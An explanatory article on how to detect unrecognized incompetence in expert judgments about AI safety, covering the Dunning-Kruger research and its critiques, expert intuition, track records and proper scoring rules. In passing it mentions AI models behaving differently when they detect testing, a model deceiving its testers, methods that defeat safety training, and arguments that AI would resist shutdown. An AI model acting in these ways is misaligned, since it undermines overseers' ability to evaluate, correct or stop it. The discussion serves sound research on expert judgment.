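# Detecting unrecognized incompetence in expert judgments about AI safety

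## What unrecognized incompetence is, and why AI safety is prone to it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Most of its questions have no settled answer, such as whether a new model is safe to release or how likely people are to lose control of AI, so governments, companies and charities that have to act on them rely heavily on experts. Some of the people who answer these questions lack the skill to do so, which would be manageable if they knew it. *Unrecognized incompetence* is the condition of someone who lacks the skill a judgment needs, is more confident than their ability warrants, and cannot see this because seeing it requires the skill they lack.

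The psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people can fail to see their own incompetence because the skills they need to do something well are often the same skills they need to judge whether it was done well. In their grammar example, a writer who does not know a rule breaks it, rereads the sentence and finds nothing wrong. Psychologists call a person's judgment of the quality of their own thinking *metacognition*, and Kruger and Dunning claimed that it tends to fail along with the skill.

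Suppose a reviewer reads that a language model passed a safety test and estimates a 1% chance of hidden misbehavior, unaware that a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Rereading the results will not reveal the mistake, because nothing in them looks wrong to someone unaware of the problem. A worried reader can make the same kind of mistake just as easily. After seeing a transcript in which a model describes a plot against its developers, this reader becomes 95% sure that the model has lasting goals of its own and never thinks to ask whether the prompt told it to play a villain.

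Bad luck, admitted ignorance and dishonesty can all look like unrecognized incompetence. A forecaster who gives a model a 20% chance of passing a coding test by June, and then sees it pass, may just have been unlucky, since one in five such forecasts should end that way. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute "not because I am an expert" but because he, a mathematician, did not really know how worried he ought to be. He is not claiming skill he lacks. A company scientist who privately puts the risk of a product at 10% but tells the regulator 1% may have excellent judgment and be lying.

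Reasonable disagreement is probably the hardest thing to tell apart from incompetence. Two researchers can read the same experiment in which a model deceived its testers and disagree about how far the result applies to ordinary use. Each can state the other's case and say what evidence would change their own mind. At least one of them is wrong, but competent researchers can be wrong about a hard question.

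### When experience turns into skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying expert intuition, Kahneman its failures and Klein its successes among firefighters and others who decide under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with outcomes, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

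A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit can meet both conditions, because infants who are developing an infection show early signs, and the nurse soon learns from a blood test whether the hunch was right. Someone who picks individual stocks doesn't meet the regularity condition, because if public information contained a useful cue, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists, but only under specifiable conditions.

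Strictly, the conditions apply to intuition, the answer that comes to mind without anyone working it out. Much of AI safety consists of explicit argument, but that argument still relies partly on intuition, because a long calculation about AI risk usually includes several numbers that someone had to guess.

### Four kinds of judgment

*Forecasts of capabilities* concern what AI systems will be able to do and by when. If someone gives a 70% chance that a model will pass a named test by next December, the result will be known by then. Broader forecasts take much longer to settle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median date AI researchers gave for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. Forecasters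 do have some regularity to learn from. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledged that nobody can predict single breakthroughs, but noted that long-run progress in many technologies, and on several AI tasks, had been impressively steady. Forecasters can also get feedback by making many short-range predictions and checking them later, though a research job doesn't require this.

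*Probabilities of harm* are much harder to check against outcomes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). That month, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It is hard to name an outcome that would count against Christiano's statement, which lacks the number and date that Hubinger's has.

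Even an extinction forecast with a deadline yields very little feedback. Suppose one expert puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check their forecasts. If humanity survives, the first expert had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second had given it 0.99, so the evidence favors the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the two figures would then lean 52% to 48% toward the lower one.

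Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that no data support such numbers. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to an expert who says one in a thousand. Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and forecasting the chance of extinction from a technology that is still changing seems similar. Forecasters do get feedback on smaller harms, such as the number of serious accidents with AI systems next year, but no one knows whether skill at predicting those would carry over to extinction.

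*Predictions of experimental results* should be an easy case, because they can be checked by running the experiment. For example, researchers can find out which of two methods better defeats a model's safety training by trying both and counting the successes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) asked 25 researchers to make predictions of this kind, with five researchers for each of five topics, including alignment. Most had published on the topic they judged. The majority vote picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the panels may have had a little skill that the test missed.

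Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for looking up papers. It was 77% accurate on a full test set of 1,585 pairs and 64.4% accurate on the 45 that the humans judged. So the environment is fairly regular and there was something to learn. The researchers probably had too little practice, because nobody in ordinary research guesses at thousands of comparisons and learns the result of each one.

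The remaining judgments are *appraisals of arguments and research*, such as whether the case that advanced AI would resist shutdown is sound, or whether a proposed safety method deserves funding. Sometimes a failed replication or a gap found in a proof provides an answer, but usually the appraiser's only feedback is the opinion of colleagues. This can be worse than no feedback, because an appraisal can influence the results that seem to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting. A grant-maker is in a similar position when the projects they favor win publications and citations partly because they received the grant.

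AI safety is prone to unrecognized incompetence because the same people often make all four kinds of judgment but get decent feedback on only some of them. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, which they think is the norm. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable and much less good at noticing signs of fraud. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, makes the same point about AI, where skill in building systems need not extend to their safety. People who spend the week getting models to work regularly see proof that they are good at something. When they turn to estimating the odds of catastrophe, they can't tell from the answer that comes to mind that it falls outside their area of skill.

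*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on using experts to evaluate AI, is more hopeful, arguing that the conditions for genuine expertise are met in precisely the areas where AI evaluation matters most. That seems right for a doctor grading a model's medical answers, but too generous for someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The outsider's difficulty

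Kruger and Dunning claim that people who lack a skill struggle to judge it in others as well as in themselves. So when experts don't notice their own lack of skill, asking somebody else to check their work may not help. An official who knows no more about AI than the expert does will miss the same mistakes.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in his 2020 essay *What Money Cannot Buy* that a buyer who cannot recognize expertise cannot buy it. If a foundation doubles its fee to get better advice on AI risk, more people will apply. Some will be excellent and others will only sound excellent, and the foundation will be no better than before at telling them apart. Hiring a consultant to choose doesn't solve the problem, because the foundation then has to recognize a good consultant.

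The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out what an outsider in this position has to go on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice facing two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the two experts give;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- appraisals by people who judge experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
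- their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot check the technical premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But the novice can see whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that a practiced debater can fake it.

Counting heads runs into the problem of followers. Write H for the claim in dispute, and suppose that expert X would endorse H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Hearing X endorse it then doubles the odds on H, since 0.8/0.4 = 2. When a second expert Y agrees, the combined weight of the evidence is

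P(X and Y endorse H | H true) / P(X and Y endorse H | H false) = [P(X | H true) / P(X | H false)] × [P(Y | X, H true) / P(Y | X, H false)].

If Y is as reliable as X and investigated independently, the last factor is also 2, and a novice who started at even odds goes to 4 to 1, or 80%. If Y repeats whatever X believes, Y would have agreed whether H was true or false, so the last factor is 1 and the novice should stay at 2 to 1, or 67%, even if a hundred more such followers agree. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle about experts who are not independent, arguing that the proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic still holds for a follower who would have agreed regardless, but a novice can seldom find out whether a researcher who echoes a famous colleague is that kind of follower.

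Agreement can also be weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. In Wen and colleagues' study, researchers sided with the majority of their own panel 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so about 69% of the time.

Experts get their credentials from other experts, so the credentials are only as reliable as the experts who award them. Interests are easier for an outsider to see, and they matter. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In AI safety, interests could bias judgments in either direction. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if the public thinks the risk is small, and an organization that raises money to fight the risk gains if the public thinks it is large. Goldman worries more about a bias that a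 whole field shares, because the experts, their critics and the people who award the credentials may then all be biased in the same direction.

### How outcomes stop the regress

Judging whether an expert is competent takes a competent tester, who must then be tested too, and this could go on forever. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises the same problem when he asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's solution is to look at track records, which he thinks may be a novice's best evidence. For example, in the year 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. A person who keeps getting such predictions right has shown that they know something, even to people who have no idea how they know it. We can then rely on that person, with some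 caution, to judge the competence of others.

So Wentworth's foundation can still buy advice on questions where results come in, and see who was right. It can't do this for questions that stay open, so most of the tests for unrecognized incompetence ask the expert something else instead. The *target question* is the one on which somebody wants the expert's judgment and whose answer nobody has yet, such as the chance of catastrophe by 2036. A *seed question* comes from the same field, but the tester knows the answer, or soon will, while the expert does not. An example is which of two attacks on a model did better in a paper that is about to appear. The weak point is the step from seed to target, because an expert may be good at one sort of question and poor at the other, as the auditors' case suggests.

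Experts' probabilities can be assessed for *calibration* and *discrimination*. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 30% of the things someone calls 30% likely should happen. Discrimination, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls "resolution", is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 30% for all ten is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Another who said 60% for the three that happened and 40% for the other seven has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, because all of the events given 60% happened and none of those given 40% did.

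It also matters how a person came to count as an expert. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about nearly everything, so he collected experts' predictions and compared them with what happened. The specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group who did forecast well. A *superforecaster* is someone chosen for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and a *domain expert* is someone chosen for training or work in the subject. Most of the people whose views on AI risk make the news are domain experts, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, says its participants are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting. Estimating the probability of catastrophe plausibly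 calls for both kinds of skill, and someone chosen for one may lack the other.

Poor discrimination is a sign that the expert lacks the skill, and poor calibration can be a sign of overconfidence. A tester cannot tell from forecasts alone whether the expert is able to notice either problem, so the tester also has to ask how well the expert thinks they did.

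## What experts' own confidence can reveal

Asking experts how confident they are is easy, but their answers alone are very weak evidence of whether they are competent. Many people believe otherwise because of a graph that Kruger and Dunning published in 1999, which seems to show that the worst performers misjudge themselves the most. The graph is accurate, but most of its shape would appear even if poor performers judged their own performance as well as good performers do.

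### The original experiments

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with undergraduates at Cornell University. In each study, the students took a test and then estimated their percentile rank among their fellow students, where 50 means exactly average. In the first test, they rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the students whose ratings best matched those of professional comedians scored highest. The other tests covered logic and grammar.

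| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's actual percentile | Bottom quarter's estimate of their own ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 12th | 58th |
| Logic (law school admission questions) | 45 | 12th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th |
| Logic (card puzzles) | 140 | 13th | 55th |

On average, the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. The top quarter underestimated themselves, but by less. In the grammar study, for example, they scored at the 89th percentile and put their ability at the 72nd.

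To test their idea that bad performers lack the skill to see their own mistakes, Kruger and Dunning invited the best and worst grammar students back a few weeks later to grade five other students' papers. The grades the worst students gave correlated less closely with the real scores (0.37 on average, against 0.66 for the best). Afterward, the best students raised their estimates of their own rank. The worst students did not lower theirs, even though they had just read several papers better than their own.

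The last study tried to teach students the skill they lacked. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, with a rule such as "if the card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other." Students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer here is A and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students, picked at random, then had a lesson of about ten minutes on how to check such rules, while the other half did something unrelated. Everyone then reviewed their own test and marked each answer right or wrong. Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson cut their estimate from 5.3 puzzles to 1.0, while those who didn't have it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

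This is the best evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, because the lesson came after the test and could not have changed anyone's score. One part of it is weaker than it looks. Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson correctly identified an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, against 3.5 for those who had not. Kruger and Dunning conclude that the lesson made bottom-quarter students about as good at monitoring themselves as the top quarter. However, students who averaged 0.3 right answers could average 9.7 correct judgments by marking every answer wrong. The students had learned that they had failed, but a test on which they had almost no right answers could not show whether they could now tell a right answer from a wrong one.

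### The same graph without any difference in self-insight

Suppose that everyone in a large class guesses that they are at the 60th percentile, whatever their skill.

| Quarter of the class | Average actual percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 60 | +47.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 60 | +22.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 60 | −2.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 60 | −27.5 |

Nobody in this imaginary class has any self-insight, so the bottom quarter cannot have less of it than the top, yet the famous pattern still appears. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this kind of objection. They answered that a purely statistical effect should make the errors at the two ends about equal, while theirs were much larger at the bottom. But the errors in the table are also unequal, because the guesses center on 60 instead of 50. The real students' guesses were sometimes close to those of the imaginary students.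 When asked about their rank on the first logic test, the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter at the 68th.

The psychologists Joachim Krueger (not to be confused with Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller made this case in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). Their account has two parts. First, most people think they are somewhat better than average, which raises all the self-estimates. The second part is *regression to the mean*. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so those with very low scores will usually have self-estimates nearer the middle. In their own replication, the errors of the lowest and highest scorers became equal once they statistically removed either part, and they found no sign that differences in metacognitive skill were responsible. Kruger and Dunning replied with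 a new analysis of their original data, arguing that regression did not adequately explain it. The lesson in logic also supports their view, since regression gives no reason why ten minutes of instruction should change anyone's estimate.

Luck also makes low scorers look more overconfident than they are. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls the usual method "double dipping" because researchers use the same test score to sort people by ability and to decide whether they overestimated. If 100 equally able students average 10 out of 20 and know it, luck will still spread out their scores on any one test. The unluckiest quarter will average about 7 and seem to overestimate by 3 points, while the luckiest quarter will seem to underestimate by the same amount. Sorting the students by their scores on half of the questions and checking their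 estimates against the other half would remove this false effect.

The ends of the scale also matter, because a student who scores 97 out of 100 has little room to guess too high. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2021) asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their exam grade halfway through the exam, offering a bonus point for predictions within three points. They showed that random error plus limits at 0 and 100 produces the familiar Dunning-Kruger curve, and concluded that the effect "does not reflect human nature." That conclusion goes too far, because their curve matched the data closely only when they assumed random error with a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of about 13. The students were also not overconfident as a group. They predicted an average of 38.6 and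 got 39.8, perhaps because they had already seen half of the questions and had a reason to be accurate.

### What is left of the effect

A fairer test looks at how widely people's self-ratings scatter. If low ability makes people worse at judging themselves, the self-ratings of less able people should fall further from the overall trend, some too high and some too low. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for this pattern in the intelligence scores of 929 people and did not find it. The correlation between measured intelligence and distance from the trend was −0.05, close to zero.

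The result depends on how the study converted self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to rate their intelligence relative to other people's, and each box counted for five IQ points. Someone who marked box 20 received a self-rated IQ of 135, higher than about 99% of people's. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, thinks this person more likely meant the 80th percentile, or an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion would shrink the overestimates of less intelligent people and inflate those of more intelligent people, which could hide a real effect. Hiller acknowledges not having tested what people mean when they mark a box, so the study is weak evidence for or against the effect.

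The most informative study is probably the one from 2021 by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. They repeated the grammar test and the first logic test with about 3,500 people each and compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In both models, people start with a general belief about their ability and adjust it according to how each answer seemed to go. They are sometimes mistaken about whether an answer was right, and the chance of this is ε. If someone's chance of answering correctly is *q*, then the chance that they believe they were correct is

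(1 − ε)*q* + ε(1 − *q*).

If ε is 0.4, a weak student with *q* = 0.3 will feel right about 46% of the answers (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), and a strong student with *q* = 0.9 will feel right about 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). So the weak student overestimates their score and the strong one underestimates theirs, even though both are equally good at checking their work. In this first model, ε is the same for everyone. In the second, ε falls as scores rise, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies.

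The second model, which let ε vary with score, fit better on both tests, and with samples this large the evidence for it was strong. But the estimated difference in ε was modest. On the logic test, ε ran from 0.50 for someone who got everything wrong, which is no better than flipping a coin, to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. On the grammar test, it ran from 0.45 to 0.35. Letting ε vary reduced squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. When people were grouped into quarters, as in the famous graph, the two models were almost impossible to tell apart.

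So low performers do seem to be somewhat worse at noticing their mistakes, but the gap is much smaller than the graph suggests, and high performers are not very good at it either. The effect also describes averages. According to a critique in Scientific American, nearly 80% of unskilled students judged their own ability fairly well. That figure depends on what counts as "fairly well," but anyone who diagnoses an individual expert with the Dunning-Kruger effect for being wrong and sounding sure is going well beyond the evidence.

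In Kruger and Dunning's grammar study, students' ratings of their general ability had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of 0.14). Their estimates of how many questions they had just answered correctly were much more closely related to their scores (0.54). A funder who wants to learn something from an expert's confidence should therefore ask about particular answers rather than general ability to judge AI risk.

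Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did, yet believe they did worse than others. Judging AI risk is hard, so an expert who modestly says that others know more may still be far too sure of their own answer.

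### Being more confident when right

*Metacognitive sensitivity* is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Jansen and colleagues describe earlier work that separates it from *bias*, a general tendency to give high confidence ratings. Someone can be overconfident on average and still have good sensitivity, so their confidence can still help a tester who accounts for the bias to identify which of their answers are more likely to be right.

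Suppose Ana and Ben each answer eight seed questions about experiments whose results are about to come out. For each question, they pick which of two methods they think did better and give their confidence, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%.

| Question | Ana's confidence | Ana's answer | Ben's confidence | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 90% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right | 60% | right |
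| 3 | 90% | right | 90% | wrong |
| 4 | 90% | right | 60% | right |
| 5 | 60% | right | 90% | right |
| 6 | 60% | wrong | 60% | wrong |
| 7 | 60% | wrong | 90% | wrong |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 60% | right |

Ana and Ben each got five out of eight right, or 62.5%, with an average confidence of 75%, so both are overconfident by 12.5 points. But Ana's confidence averaged 84% when she was right and 60% when she was wrong, a gap of 24 points. Ben's averaged 72% when he was right and 80% when he was wrong, a gap of −8 points.

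We can also measure this by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Ana and Ben each have 15 such pairs. Ana scores 13.5 out of 15, or 0.90, and Ben scores 5.5, or 0.37. A person whose confidence was unrelated to being right would score about 0.5.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on their advice. A funder who got a second opinion on the four answers each expert was least sure of would catch all three of Ana's mistakes but only one of Ben's. Telling both experts to be less confident would correct their average confidence, but Ben's confidence still wouldn't show which of his answers were most likely to be wrong.

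Eight questions are far too few for a real test. If Ana's three mistakes were distributed at random, there would be about a 7% chance that all of them were among her four low-confidence answers. With 40 questions in the same proportions, that chance would be less than one in a million. The questions also need to vary in difficulty, since someone who finds them all equally hard has no reason to be surer of one answer than another.

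Low sensitivity does not amount to unrecognized incompetence either. Someone who knows nothing about the experiments and gives 50% for every answer has no sensitivity but claims no skill. Ben is more worrying because he gives 90% on half the questions and does no better than chance on them.

### Skilled people who misjudged their own work

Kruger and Dunning's participants were students taking short tests, and experienced professionals might judge their own performance more accurately. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found some evidence on this while studying how much AI tools were helping programmers.

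Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed.

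These people were good at their jobs, and they made the second estimate after doing the work. They probably failed to learn from it because each person did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task took both with and without AI. Outside experts did even worse. Machine learning specialists, some of them from leading AI companies, predicted that AI would save 38% of the time, and economists predicted 39%.

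The slowdown itself is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. By the following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the experiment was no longer giving a reliable answer, mainly because many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most. In METR's (2026) raw figures, the original developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

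This doesn't make the developers' earlier estimates right. Someone who said "AI saves me 20%" in both years would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and perhaps about right a year later because the tools had changed, even though they had learned nothing in between. Their confidence would not have helped anyone tell which year's estimate was accurate.

In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Their answers were fairly consistent with one another, but METR notes that consistent answers can still be wrong. Seven people gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans weakly toward thinking that its staff were closer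 to the truth because they knew how badly people had misjudged this before. If so, learning about measured errors can help people judge themselves better, though the staff may also have overcorrected or had different work.

Knowing about AI may not help people judge how well they work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2025), Fernandes and colleagues had people solve law school admission problems with ChatGPT. They overestimated their scores by about four points out of 20, and those with more AI literacy overestimated more. This counts against the assumption that people who understand the technology will automatically know when they are using it badly, although the correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

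METR's trial and the AI-literacy study undermine the idea that professional experience or knowledge of AI is enough to make someone's self-assessment trustworthy. Neither study tested judgments of AI risk, however, and a developer who is wrong about how fast they work may still be right about whether advanced AI would resist shutdown.

### Asking how strong the evidence is

An expert who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe may have studied the question for years or may have picked a number that sounded moderate. *Beyond Pdoom*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts how strong their evidence is as well. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

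The brief uses two measures, *belief* and *plausibility*, which are defined exactly in Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence that lets people leave some of their judgment uncommitted. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of the weight of the evidence supports a catastrophe, 30% supports there being none, and 60% favors neither. Belief in catastrophe is the share that supports it, 0.10. Plausibility is the share that does not count against it, 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The gap between the two shows how much the expert thinks is unknown. Another expert might give 0.08 and 0.12. Both might say "about 10%" if asked for one number, which would hide how much more the first expert thinks is unknown.

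Experts can report only the ignorance they know about. The reviewer who trusted a passed safety test, unaware that models can behave differently when tested, might put 1% of the weight on hidden misbehavior, put 94% against it, and leave 5% open. That gives a belief of 0.01 and a plausibility of 0.06. After learning about the problem, the reviewer might leave 60% open and put only 39% against, which raises the plausibility to 0.61. The test result hasn't changed, but the range between belief and plausibility is twelve times wider because the reviewer is better informed.

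A worried expert can have the same problem. The reader who mistook a model's role-played plot for a real one could report a belief of 0.90 and a plausibility of 0.97. Someone who had checked the prompt and ruled out every innocent explanation could report the same narrow range.

CSET's questions are useful for finding experts who know that their evidence is thin, but those experts are not the ones with unrecognized incompetence. A tester can catch a little more by including invented technical terms and seeing who claims to know them. To judge how much weight a claim of strong evidence deserves, the tester also has to ask experts how strong their evidence is on seed questions, whose answers are already known. Suppose two experts each claim strong evidence on 20 yes-or-no seed questions, and one gets 18 right while the other gets 11. If both then claim strong evidence about a similar question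 that is still open, the first expert's claim deserves some weight and the second's deserves very little. If nobody has tested an expert, their confidence is no reason to trust or dismiss what they say about AI risk.

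## Scoring probability forecasts against outcomes

The most direct way to learn whether someone can forecast is to record their forecasts and compare them with what happens. This approach goes back to Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock questioned 284 people who were paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. He often asked them to divide 100% among three possibilities, such as military spending staying about the same, going up, or going down. The specialists barely beat chance, which here means giving each possibility a third. They did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and no better inside their specialty than well-read outsiders.

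These results were averages, though. Experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory, so assessing a particular AI expert requires that expert's own forecasts.

### Setting up the test

The tester first fixes the exact wording of each question and a rule for settling it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked at old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. One from 1964 was "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," with no standard for how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. "AI will do most programming by 2028" is also too vague, because "most" could refer to lines of code or to hours of work. A tester could score forecasts of whether the maintainers of a named coding benchmark will report, by December 31, 2027, that an AI system has solved at least 95% of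 the benchmark's tasks. The rule should also cover what happens if the maintainers stop publishing results.

Forecasting questions need to be hard enough to require skill, but possible to answer. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) calls this the "Goldilocks zone." Nobody can name the president of the United States 25 years ahead, and it was easy to see that North Korea was more likely than Iceland to spread nuclear weapons. Questions about things that change slowly, such as national borders, are between these extremes.

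The expert then states a probability, and the tester records it with the date. Once the outcome is known, the question is a *settled question*. The tester scores the expert's answers to the settled questions and compares the result with the score of a simple baseline on the same questions. The baseline might be 50% every time, the past rate of similar events, or an extension of a recent trend.

Simple baselines are hard to beat. In two tournaments described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), social scientists predicted things such as political polarization and life satisfaction. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models. *Prediction markets*, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability, can also fail to beat simple baselines. *Prediction Markets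 Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) suggests that this may happen in that field because the people betting usually know little epidemiology.

Where a market exists, its price is also a baseline. *The copier line* analyzed 527 entries in ForecastBench, a public test of how well AI systems forecast. On questions taken from markets, 442 of the entries did significantly worse than copying the market price, and none did significantly better. A human expert could also copy the price and earn a good score without knowing anything about the subject. To prevent this, the tester can use questions that no market covers or give credit only for improving on the price.

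### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. If *p* is the probability of an event and *o* is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, then over *N* questions

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)².

The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better.

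| Probability given to the event | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The scores differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. Going from 99% to 100% on something that doesn't happen adds only 0.02 to the Brier score for that question but makes the logarithmic score infinite, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it. A tester might want that severity when the subject is catastrophe, but one careless "100%" would then swamp everything else the expert said. (These formulas are for yes-or-no questions. An expert who gives a range for a quantity, such as the cost of training a model, needs a different score.)

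Under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by saying what they really think. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Their expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30.

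The expected logarithmic score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and positive when *p* is above *q*. So the expected score is again lowest when the forecaster answers honestly, with *p* = *q*.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward people for misstating their beliefs. If the tester used the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it, a person who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. People would then learn to exaggerate, and the tester would mistake the exaggeration for overconfidence.

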